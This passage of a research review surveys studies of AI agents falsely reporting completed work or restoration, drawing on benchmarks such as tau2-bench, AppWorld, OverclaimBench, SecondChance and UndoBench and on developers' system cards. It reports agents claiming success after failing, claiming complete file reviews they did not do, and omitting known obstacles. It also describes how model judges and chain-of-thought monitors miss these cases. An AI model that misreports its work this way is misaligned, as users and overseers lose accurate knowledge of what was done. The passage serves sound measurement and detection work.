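| Unfaithful claims found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

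F1 combines precision and recall into one score, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector improved macro-F1 by 12.64 percentage points over the baseline, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.71 to 15.49. It missed 63 of the 484 unfaithful claims and raised 42 false alarms, while the baseline missed 195 and raised 78 false alarms.

The difference is large enough that a user who asks a second model to "check this report" will probably get much less than the model can deliver. The taxonomy may not explain the difference, because FaithDetector also had a more structured procedure. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels may share some errors with the detector, which would inflate its score.

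The human annotators and FaithDetector sometimes disagreed about how much evidence a claim needs. In one case, an agent reported that the command `npm install` had created package-lock.json. The record showed that the file had not existed before and that the command had succeeded. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. The annotators' view is reasonable for ordinary completion claims, but the detector's stricter standard is safer for restoration claims because a restore command can succeed on the wrong folder.

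FaithDetector compares an agent's words with records and never opens the files, so it would probably miss a report that repeats a tool's false message, like the one from Cline's editing tool. It can show that an agent had no basis for saying "restored", but confirming that the files are back still requires a state check.

### Which figures support a rate

The percentages in these studies look comparable, but each is a share of something different.

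| Study | Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 11% lied | Public complaints that showed the agent's reaction |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 15.7% made unsupported claims of action | Confirmed safety incidents on issue trackers |
| Wang and colleagues | 37% and 57% omitted or denied harm | Harmful sessions in rebuilt incidents, for two models |
| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% misreported their work | Episodes in which a developer objected |
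| Yang and colleagues | 37.24% had an unfaithful claim | Sampled work reports |

A share of complaints depends on what else people complain about. If agents stopped deleting files but kept making false claims as often as before, false claims would make up a larger share of complaints without becoming more common. The figures of 11% of cases in one study and 37% in another therefore don't show that false reports increased, or that the true rate lies between the two.

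Tang and colleagues' data yield a rough count of 18 challenged self-reports per 100 sessions. This is not the share of sessions with a false report, because one session can contain several episodes and developers don't challenge false reports they believe.

Only Yang and colleagues' sample can be used to estimate how often reports are false in ordinary work, because they chose the reports without regard to whether anyone had complained. Wang and colleagues' counts support a narrower rate, for two models that had already caused harm in simulated environments. That is closer to the situation of an agent claiming to have restored something, but the counts cover whether the models disclosed the harm, not whether they repaired it.

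The rate of false restoration claims could be higher or lower than 37%. Errors should be more likely because an agent makes such a claim after something has gone wrong, often about a state it has not seen. But restoring a file can take a single Git command, which is simpler than most programming tasks. To measure the rate, researchers would have to find every restoration claim in a set of sessions and compare each with the actual files or database. Existing logs don't allow this because, as Yang and colleagues note, nobody can rebuild the original environments from the transcripts.

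## How often completion claims prove false in benchmarks and developers' tests

In a benchmark, unlike in a recorded session, researchers control the agent's environment, and a program can compare the agent's claims with the final state or with a full record of its actions. Two studies from 2026 used benchmarks to count false claims of completed work. Neither looked at restoration claims in particular, but "I have restored all 54 files" is much like "I have reviewed all 54 files", and an agent can get both wrong in the same way.

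### False success in simulated customer service

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 recorded runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench. The runs covered eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In this benchmark, an agent handles customer requests for an airline, a retailer or a phone company, and a second language model plays the customer. At the end of each run, a program records a success if the final state matches what the task required and a failure if it doesn't.

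The agents failed 1,730 times. Advani searched the closing message of each failed run for phrases that claimed completion, such as "successfully", "has been" or "you're all set", and for phrases that admitted failure, such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human. Advani classified the 616 runs with only claims as false successes and the 753 with only admissions as honest failures. The other 361 had both or neither and were classified as ambiguous.

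The phrase search was crude but fairly accurate. Human labels matched its results for 91.5% of the 200 labeled failures that were checked, including 92 of 100 false successes. GPT-5, given the same definitions, matched the human labels less often (83.5%).

The benchmark can label a run a false success even when the agent's closing message is true, because it grades the whole final state and the message may mention only part of it. For example, an agent could cancel the right reservation, refund the wrong amount, and truthfully write "your reservation has been canceled". This matters little for restoration, because a user who gets back only half of a deleted folder is still misled by a true statement about that half.

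### From failures to claims

Advani reports false successes mainly as a share of failed runs, about 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks. A user who has just read "your refund has been processed" doesn't yet know whether the run failed, so they need to know what share of such claims are false.

By the study's counts, roughly 7.0% of the agents' completion claims were false (616 of 8,762). This assumes that every successful run also ended with a completion claim, which adds 8,146 true claims to the 616 false ones. The same calculation works for each type of business. Advani gives the telecom count directly, and the other two can be calculated from the rounded percentages and the total.

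| Domain | Successes | Failures | False successes | Share of failures | Share of completion claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,404 | 393 | about 177 | 45% | 11.2% |
| Retail | 3,134 | 895 | about 424 | 47% | 11.9% |
| Telecom | 3,608 | 442 | 15 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 8,146 | 1,730 | 616 | 36% | 7.0% |

The assumption behind the last column favors the agents, because a run can succeed without any claim of a completed action. In customer service, for example, the right outcome is sometimes to refuse a request. If only half of the successful runs ended with a claim, the overall share of false claims would be 13%. Some of the ambiguous runs probably also contain false claims, and counting all 361 as false would raise the 7.0% to 10.7%.

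The share of false claims depends on two things, how often the agent succeeds (*s*) and how often it claims success after failing (*f*):

share of claims that are false = *f*(1 − *s*) / (*f*(1 − *s*) + *s*)

In tau2-bench, *s* was 82.5% and *f* was 35.6%, which gives the 7.0%. If an agent that was just as likely to misreport a failure took on harder work and succeeded only half the time, 26% of its claims would be false. A claim to have restored a file with one Git command therefore deserves more trust than a claim to have rebuilt a damaged database, even from the same agent.

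False successes were much rarer in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also act and can check whether the problem is gone instead of relying on the agent's word. Agents failed about half as often there as in the other domains, and in 79% of those failures they did not falsely claim success. Advani hypothesizes that agents make fewer false claims when somebody else can see the state. The evidence is limited because tau2-bench has only one domain of this kind, with 15 false successes, and the telecom tasks also differ from the others in other ways.

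False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures, 30% to 35% of those of the two Claude models, and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. These are again shares of failures, so they can't be used to rank the models by how many of their claims are false. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Advani found that in the false successes this reasoning contained arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

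### False success in AppWorld

Labels that depend on phrases leave some room for doubt, so Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps such as those for payments, music and shopping. An AppWorld agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, so no one has to interpret its prose. Automated tests then check the state of the apps. Two of the four agent designs always wrote "success" when they finished, and Advani left them out.

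The other two designs produced 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. In 1,425 of these (75.8%), the agent had written "success". Agents using these designs wrote "success" 2,014 times in total, so 71% of their success claims were false. They wrote "fail" 454 times and were correct every time. The status field doesn't record whether an agent declared a task impossible, only whether it reported success or failure.

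The share of completion claims that are false depends heavily on how often agents succeed. False successes made up 76% of failures in AppWorld and 36% in tau2-bench, but they made up 71% of completion claims in AppWorld and only 7% in tau2-bench, because the AppWorld agents failed most of their tasks. Those agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all far behind the models of late 2026, so the 71% is a poor guide to current agents.

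The sequence of the agents' actions is more informative. Runs with a false success typically contained many requests to read data, such as fetching a payment history several times, and then a report of success with nothing changed. Honest failures more often contained repeated attempts to change something, such as placing the same order two or three times. An agent that lists the contents of a backup folder and then says the files are back would fit the first pattern. If the files were missing and the record shows no writes, the claim is false.

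When agents failed AppWorld tasks, they were most likely to claim success on the easiest ones, doing so in 88.2% of failures, compared with 70.1% on the hardest. On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 requests on average, while those that admitted failure had made 37. The agents that made false claims seem to have stopped early, when the task looked finished.

### Model judges and word counts

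Companies that run thousands of agent sessions can't have people check each one, so they often have a second language model judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 295 tau2-bench runs. Advani gave the judges several sets of instructions, sometimes with a checklist or with the agent's own messages removed.

Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge finds a random false success more suspicious than a random true one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best result was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the closing message removed. Giving it the full task specification, including the expected actions, didn't help (0.632).

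Confident wording appears to have raised the judges' ratings. When Advani compared false successes with honest failures, the judges consistently rated the false successes as more complete, although the agent had failed in both. Removing the closing message only partly solves this, since earlier messages can be worded just as confidently.

Much simpler programs did better. One counted words and word pairs, gave more weight to rare ones, and combined the weighted counts using logistic regression, a standard statistical method. It scored 0.849 on tasks absent from its training data, while a neural network with 184 million parameters scored 0.827. A detector built on word counts also takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a model judge.

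The comparison favors the detectors in some ways, because they had learned from labeled runs in the same three domains and the judges had not. When Advani trained detectors on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, they scored between 0.66 and 0.70, close to the best judge. With 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain, the logistic regression's score rose to 0.827. Anyone who wanted such a detector for restoration claims would first have to collect and check a few hundred claims.

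The detectors may also have partly learned to recognize the closing phrases that Advani used to label false successes. Removing the closing message lowered the score only from 0.932 to 0.924. But those scores appear to come from an easier test in which the same tasks occur in both the training and test data, so a detector could have learned which tasks agents tend to fail.

Advani also compared the methods as filters for human review. With 10% of runs flagged, the detector caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. Advani concludes that the detector finds four to eight times as many false successes for the same human effort, but the published figures imply that the two methods were tested on different mixes of runs. Half of the detector's flags were correct, so it caught false successes in 5% of all runs. If those were 72% of the false successes, about 7% of the runs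 were false successes. The judge's flags were correct 58% of the time, and the same calculation gives about 45%. When 45% of runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of them.

The detector still outperforms the judge after this correction. Its flags were correct about seven times as often as random picks from its set would have been, compared with only 1.3 times for the judge's flags. But half of the detector's flags were false alarms, and Advani recommends it only for deciding which runs a person should look at first.

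The AppWorld comparison, in which the best judge scored 0.537 and a detector 0.953, overstates the detector's advantage. Advani used only failed runs, some with "success" in the status field and some with "fail". A perfect judge, asked whether the agent had completed the task, would therefore answer "no" every time and score about 0.5. The detector learned to predict which word the agent had written in the status field, which anyone can read directly.

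Model judges may still be useful despite these results. FaithDetector detected 87% of the unfaithful claims in Yang and colleagues' sample. It uses a much newer model and checks each claim against the record instead of giving one verdict on the whole run.

### OverclaimBench

Advani's agents could fail because a task was too hard for them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would do all of the work on feasible but tedious tasks and, if not, whether they would admit it.

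The resulting benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five file reviews. Agents audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review the configuration of a company's servers (100 files), decide whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files), vet a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files), and plan a software team's work from its backlog (519 documents). The files for each review fit within every tested model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Every prompt asks the agent to report how it scoped its review.

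Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models up to 20 times on each task. The eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own command-line tools, such as Claude Code and Codex, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. The researchers counted a file as touched if the tool output the agent received included at least one line of text found only in that file. This is a lenient standard, since an agent could meet it by running one search across a folder.

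Even so, the agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the final report from each of these incomplete runs with the list of files the agent had touched. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 runs, didn't mention the untouched files in 213, and disclosed them in 152. The researchers call the first two outcomes misleading, and they account for 80.4% of the incomplete runs.

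| Model | Runs | All files touched | Gap admitted | Gap not mentioned | Complete review falsely claimed | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
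| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

Gemini has only 40 runs because it refused the three code reviews. Grok rarely made a false claim but usually did not mention the gap. Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or falsely claimed that the review was complete.

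The 80.4%, like Advani's 45%, is a share of runs that had already gone wrong. To judge how far to trust a claim of complete review, a user needs the share of all such claims that are false. If the agents made that claim in all 366 runs where they did touch every file, then 409 of 775 claims, or 53%, were false. If they made it in fewer of those runs, the share of false claims was higher.

The agents met the stricter standard of completeness, reading every distinctive line, in only 19.3% of runs. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, they read less than half of the lines. An agent that confirms a restoration by reading only the top of each file could truthfully say it had opened them all without examining most of the content.

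To measure the consequences, Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four defects in each set of files, including a backup job that reported success while failing. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. The false claim didn't cause the misses, since agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more (76.8%). Across all runs, agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read the evidence for it and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. But a user who knows that a review is partial has a reason to finish it.

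Reading a file did not guarantee an accurate report of it either. When the researchers gave a model a single proof with a faulty step, in some runs it approved the proof and restated the step correctly without noting the change. It had apparently described the expected argument instead of the one in the file. A model asked to confirm that a restored file is intact could make the same mistake, especially with a standard configuration file that has one non-default value.

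A further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models tested whether delegation helps. In half of them, the agent had to hand parts of the work to subagents, which it starts and directs, and in the other half it had to work alone. Delegation reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and Smyth and colleagues stress that subagents do not improve honesty. The share of all runs with misleading reports, which matters more when choosing a way of working, fell from 46% to 31% because more reviews were complete.

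Smyth and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training rewards reports that look successful because the evaluator often can't tell claimed work from completed work. They point out that after an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained on infeasible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. The three later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of incomplete runs. Learning to admit that a task is impossible apparently did not carry over to reporting unfinished work on feasible tasks.

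The rates are specific to demanding reviews. The researchers made the file collections large and scattered the evidence because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. They also designed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which could have biased the results against Claude models. Reviewing 519 documents is much more like checking a restored project with hundreds of files than like restoring one file.

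### How a passing test can endorse a false claim

Both studies depend on a grader, which can also be wrong in the agent's favor. In programming benchmarks, the grader usually runs tests on the agent's proposed code change. A pass shows that the program gave the expected results for the tested inputs. If the agent says "the bug is fixed" but the bug still occurs with an untested input, the benchmark records a success and the false claim counts as true.

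Passing tests are especially weak evidence that a file was restored. Suppose an agent deletes a settings file and rewrites it from memory, with a timeout of 30 seconds where the original had 300. All 200 tests still pass because none waits longer than a second. The agent reports that it restored the file and that all tests pass. The test result is true and appears to support the claim of restoration, but no test compared the new file with the original. Passing tests are even weaker evidence if the agent edited or deleted any that failed.

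Graders that inspect the final state have a different weakness, because an agent can reach the right result in the wrong way. Advani cites Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), who examined runs that an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark had marked as successful. They found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of these runs, such as skipping a required policy check or making up a communication. The agents in some of the 8,146 successes in Advani's own data may likewise have made false statements about how they reached the result, and the 7% figure would not include those.

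Such statements matter more when an agent restores a file than when it issues a refund, because a file rewritten from memory can pass the same tests as a backup copy but is more likely to be wrong in parts the tests don't cover.

### What developers report about their own models

AI developers test their models for false reports before release and publish some of the results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. They can run tests that outsiders can't, on unreleased models and on their own employees' real tasks. They also decide which tests to run and which numbers to publish, and they can train a model on tasks that resemble the tests.

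Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a score for "false completion claims", according to Smyth and colleagues. It also covers how honestly the models summarize their coding work. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarized the card, reports that 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6 on the same test. But the 4.6% can't serve as a general rate of false reports. Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 100 runs on OverclaimBench, which uses different tasks and a different standard for what counts as dishonest.

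Newer versions aren't always more honest. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often asserted something it knew to be false when the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) asked it to. Smyth and colleagues quote the card for Opus 5 as saying that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". If a subagent wrongly reports that it restored a folder, the main agent may repeat this to the user as fact.

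OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests of what a model tells the user. One counts misleading statements in final messages about coding tasks, including false reports of completed actions or checks. GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra. The other test measures how often a model fails to mention that a search tool it needs is unavailable, which GPT-5.6 Sol did ten times as often. For the coding test, OpenAI chose tasks likely to elicit dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage it in its products, so the results can be used to compare the two models but not to estimate how often either one misleads users in practice.

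OpenAI simulated coding work using 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex. It removed the final turn of each conversation and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new one, while another model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor then rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4. It flagged Astra at level 1 or 2 in 13.62% of tasks and Sol in 19.46%. It flagged Astra at level 3 or above in 34 tasks and Sol in 73.

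OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" as an example of low-severity misbehavior and deleting cloud data without permission as an example of level 3. The percentages for levels 1 and 2 also include other kinds of misbehavior, so they aren't rates of overclaiming. Rating overclaiming as low severity makes sense for ordinary coding, where the next test will probably expose the error. But when an agent falsely says it restored deleted data, the user may not try to recover it until it's too late, so rating that claim as minor would understate the harm.

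The monitor judged misbehavior from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it acts or answers. The same card reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there, so part of the decline in flags could be because its reasoning reveals less. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks with such signs, severe flags were still about 57% less common for GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that written suspicion doesn't explain the improvement. The exclusion would have missed tasks where the model suspected a test but didn't write that down.

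OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next release, includes a test named "Blocker Deception". According to Mowshowitz's account of the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when they reported their work, which bears directly on restoration claims. Mowshowitz is skeptical even of the largely unchanged results because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests, and he expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

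Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, quotes a news headline that the model is "twice as likely to hide coding failures" and notes that it omits what the model is being compared with. Without a starting rate, "twice as likely" could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 60%, and a user would treat the model's reports very differently in each case.

An agent can leave an obstacle out of its report without stating anything false. If it restores nine files and finds no copy of the tenth, it can report only the nine, and the user will learn about the tenth only by comparing the folder with a list of what it used to contain.

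## Experiments in which agents must repair their own errors

Benchmarks that count false completion claims usually start the agent in an undamaged environment. To test whether agents can repair errors, researchers have to start them after an error has occurred and check the state at the end. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that researchers had studied rollback as a mechanism but had almost never measured how well agents perform it. Several benchmarks published in the fall of 2026 measure this, though they test the repaired state more thoroughly than the agent's report of the repair.

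### SecondChance

In SecondChance, Dokme and colleagues gave different agents the same errors to repair. The errors came from attempts by ten open-weight models at tasks in tau2-bench, AppWorld and BFCL, a benchmark of scripted requests that agents fulfill by calling functions in simulated applications. A program searched 4,568 recorded attempts for changes that departed from the reference solution, and the researchers selected 129 errors from the results. For each error, they saved the conversation up to that point and the state of the environment right after it.

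An agent then resumed from a fresh copy, with one of four levels of help:

- no help
- a notice that an earlier action had been a mistake
- the notice and the location of the mistaken action
- a repair plan, which also described what the action had changed, a verified way to undo it if the researchers had one, and when to involve the user

Twelve models produced 5,760 runs. The researchers scored separately whether the error was gone at the end, whether the task succeeded, and whether data that should have stayed the same was unchanged. A complete recovery required all three. In tau2-bench, which includes a simulated customer, the agent also had to follow the company's policy, achieve what the customer wanted, tell the customer about the error, and make no false claims.

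The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, completed 16% of recoveries without help and 27% with a plan. The table gives the totals for all models, with runs that corrected the error listed first and complete recoveries second.

| Help given | tau2-bench (455 runs per level) | BFCL (444) | AppWorld (538) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 / 8 | 11 / 7 | 8 / 7 |
| Notice | 11 / 9 | 11 / 7 | 11 / 11 |
| Location | 14 / 11 | 11 / 5 | 8 / 8 |
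| Repair plan | 54 / 17 | 72 / 37 | 25 / 18 |

For most models, a notice that something was wrong made almost no difference, and a user who writes "you broke something, put it back" gives the agent little more than that. A plan helped much more, but whoever writes it must know what changed. Even a plan that listed the exact calls to make was often not enough. In a separate test on BFCL errors, ten open-weight models with such a plan corrected the error in only 74 of 180 runs.

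These low rates partly reflect the choice of errors, since the researchers knew of no fix for 72 of the 129. On the 37 tau2-bench and BFCL errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol with a plan corrected 81% and completed 54% of recoveries. GPT-6.1-sol ran at a low reasoning setting, and the study included no models from Anthropic or Google's Gemini line, so the results probably understate what the strongest agents can do. Most agents were repairing errors from another model's attempt, not their own.

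Finishing the task was poor evidence that the agent had repaired the damage. Of 84 AppWorld runs that passed the benchmark's tests, 40 left the original error in place. In a supporting study, GPT-5.5 passed the tau2-bench tests in 36 of 54 unaided runs and corrected the error in none of them. Agents also repaired errors without finishing the task. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 38 tau2-bench errors but never achieved what the customer had asked for.

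In 57 of the open-weight models' BFCL runs with a plan, the agent corrected the error at some point, but in 10 of those it later undid the correction through actions the user hadn't requested. When the researchers made the correction themselves before handing the task to the agent, the agent still undid it in 20 of 180 runs. An agent can therefore restore a file, report this truthfully, and damage the file again before the session ends. A state check right after the repair wouldn't detect the later damage, so the user needs another check at the end of the session.

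### What the agents told the user

On the tau2-bench errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74% of its runs without a plan. No other model did so in more than 6%, even when given a notice or the error's location.

With a plan, six models told the customer about the error in more than 60% of their runs, but the plan had prompted them to. Admitting the error also did not reliably mean that a model had fixed it. In these runs, gpt-oss-20b acknowledged the error 61% of the time and never corrected it. A language model judged whether each agent had acknowledged the error, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones.

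GPT-6.1-sol often fixed the error before mentioning it. It did this in nine of its eleven complete recoveries in tau2-bench when it had the error's location. Dokme and colleagues accept this order because the correction restores the user's own data. But if the agent is wrong about the error, the user learns of the repair only after it has changed the data again. This is a good reason to ask for a baseline before any repair begins.

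Dokme and colleagues do not report how often agents made false claims, although a false claim prevented a run from counting as a complete recovery. They used a model judge to review 279 runs in which the agent had corrected the error, and rejected six for all reasons combined, so at most about 2% were shown to contain a false claim.

That figure is weak evidence of how often agents falsely claim to have restored something. The 279 reviewed runs exclude every case in which an agent said the error was fixed when it wasn't, because runs that left the error in place failed at an earlier stage. An agent that has corrected the error is usually telling the truth when it says so.

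*Failure as a Process* (2026), an analysis of command-line coding agents, reports that agents unable to recover commonly fake success instead of reporting failure.

### Known fixes and impossible ones

The labels Dokme and colleagues gave the errors (demonstrated fix, proven impossible or unknown) can also be used to check agents' claims that recovery is impossible. The researchers did not count such claims, but others could use their dataset to do so.

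Agents' failed attempts can't substitute for these labels. Among the 57 errors with a demonstrated fix, there were 12 that no model ever corrected, and anyone who judged by the agents' results would have called those 12 impossible to fix. In some runs, agents also corrected four errors labeled "unknown", but no run corrected an error that the researchers had proved impossible to fix.

One of the impossible cases began when a user asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist function at that point, so it placed an order to buy one share and told the user that the stock was on the watchlist. The trading system can mark an order as canceled but cannot remove it, and its order counter only goes up, so nobody could return the records to their earlier state.

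"Impossible" here means that the exact earlier state could not be restored. Canceling the order would still have been a useful partial remedy, but a user told only that "this can't be undone" might not have thought to ask for it. An accurate report would say that the order can be canceled but will remain in the history.

The researchers also looked at when recovery becomes impossible. Of 30 recorded BFCL attempts, nine contained an error that could not be corrected once made, 14 had errors that were still fixable at the end, and seven were unclear. They found no case in which an error was fixable at first but became unfixable later. Real services, however, can limit the time available for recovery. Railway, for example, allows 48 hours to undo a deletion.

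### When an agent repeats an action that worked

An agent can also cause damage by retrying. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studies lost acknowledgments, where a server carries out a request but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the request was to charge a card, the agent sees only a timeout and can't tell whether the charge went through, so trying again may charge the customer twice.

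The researchers ran each task twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with the fault, to separate poor recovery from general incompetence. The main study used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, on 12 business workflows. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs. When the normal run succeeded, the matching run with the fault succeeded only 46.7% of the time.

The results depended heavily on how the system handled errors. When a simple rule resent each failed call up to three times, 53.3% of faulty runs produced a duplicate, such as a second charge. Newer models did no better under this rule, with duplicates in 65.6% of runs for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51.3% for GLM-5.2. These rates probably reflect the rule as much as the models' judgment.

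Most of the problem disappeared when the server could detect a repeated request by its idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when a program resends the request. With this protection on all 12 workflows, the two newer models recovered in 97.2% of the cases where the normal run had succeeded, and they created no duplicates.

The same fault could occur while an agent restores deleted database rows. If the first insertion succeeds but the confirmation is lost, a second attempt may leave two copies of every row. A check that only confirms the deleted rows are present would miss the duplicates, but comparing the row count with the baseline would reveal them. UndoBench detects such duplicates because it examines both the final state and a log of every change.

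Interruptions partway through a change were harder to handle. In four multi-step workflows, resending calls never led to recovery. Following a rule to inspect the state before retrying succeeded in 80 of 309 cases. All 80 were in one workflow, where the agent could see that a new version of a service was already running and had permission to finish switching to it. In another workflow, a leftover lock file blocked Git, and the agent had no permitted way to clear it. An agent that reports a failed restoration should also say how far it got, because the state may match neither the old version nor the new one.

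Sah and colleagues scored states and actions, not the agents' reports. Their results show how an honest report could still be wrong, as when an agent says "the payment failed" after a timeout but the payment succeeded.

### Restored states that behave the same

Comparing two screenshots is a weak test of restoration because a hidden settings file can change while the screen looks the same. Under the definition in *Lost in Recovery*, which covers hidden changes, an agent has recovered an earlier state if the same later actions lead to the same outcomes from the recovered state as from the original one.

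To apply this, the researchers recorded successful runs of desktop agents. They replayed each run three times and kept only those that succeeded every time, so that a later failure would not simply be due to chance. They then replayed a run partway, had an agent take one or more wrong steps, and let it try to return to where it had been. Finally, they replayed the rest of the original actions. A recovery counted only if these actions completed the task and the recovered screen closely matched the original.

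Agents rarely restored the earlier state without being told to. With up to two steps allowed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27.0% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 17.9%. With up to ten steps, their rates fell to 6.4% and 5.2%, probably because the extra steps took them further along in the task. Explicit instructions to recover raised success by an average of 17.9 percentage points across the models and both operating systems. The researchers conclude that agents have some ability to restore a state but seldom use it unless asked.

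The instructions came with a screenshot of the target state, and some versions also included a history or summary of the steps leading to it. Users whose agent has just deleted something often have neither, so the repair is harder than in the experiment.

The researchers also had people judge cases where their test disagreed with an alternative. People sided with the full test 82% of the time over a version that only replayed the actions, 63% of the time over one that only compared screenshots, and 54% of the time over GPT-5.4's verdicts. Each comparison used 50 cases, so the last result is compatible with no difference.

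The definition is demanding, but replaying one sequence of actions tests only part of it. If an agent restores a spreadsheet but loses an unrelated folder, the recovery still passes as long as none of the remaining actions open that folder and the screen doesn't show it. A user can apply the same idea by running a restored program on inputs with known results, but still needs a direct comparison for files the program doesn't use.

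### Repairs in the wrong place

An agent may sincerely report a repair after fixing only the errors it could see. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to collect subscription charges, write them up in a memo and draft a post about them. The agent overlooked seven real payment records and invented charges, which appeared in both the memo and the post. Correcting only the post would have left the memo wrong and the real charges missing.

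The researchers collected 619 failed runs from six models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and had each model resume from its own mistakes, between 0 and 25 steps after the error. Without help, GPT 5.5 recovered in 21.7% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 23.7%. Telling them the location of the error raised these rates to 42.0% and 41.0%, a much larger gain than most models in SecondChance got from the same kind of hint. The models and tasks differ between the studies, so SecondChance alone does not show that pointing out an error is useless.

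In failures that spread across several applications, agents given no help returned to the application where the error began in only 33% of runs. In the rest, they worked on later outputs, and none of those runs recovered. When agents were told where the error began, they returned there in 93% of runs, but only 9% recovered. Most of these runs came from much weaker open-weight models.

Agents were especially unlikely to recover from errors in deciding when to stop, such as declaring a task complete too early or repeating the same actions until time ran out. These errors accounted for 23.5% of the original failures but only two of the 86 recoveries among agents that resumed right after the error and knew its location. Asking an agent "are you sure you restored it?" may therefore achieve little unless the question comes with evidence, such as a list of the files that are still missing.

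Agents also recovered less often when repair was delayed. They could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, and no model recovered without help 25 steps after its error, when the screenshot of the mistake was no longer available. More damage had also accumulated by then, so the missing screenshot may not explain the whole decline. Still, it makes sense to ask for a repair early and to keep evidence of the error outside the agent's limited memory.

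### Deleted records and features

Few of these experiments test the case that worries users most, in which an agent deletes something, tries to restore it and reports the result. The closest match in SecondChance is six AppWorld errors that each removed a record. All six had a demonstrated fix, but ten open-weight models that tried each one with a repair plan restored the record in only 2 of 60 runs. AppWorld has no simulated user, so the researchers did not score whether the agents told anyone about the missing records.

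Coding agents sometimes delete a feature because that is the quickest way to remove its faults. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents had to fix the problems that a proposed code change introduced. Working alone, Anthropic's Fable model removed the feature in 44 of 125 runs and its Sonnet model in 31. With an external checker that reported removed features along with other problems, Fable removed the feature in 0 runs and Sonnet in 2.

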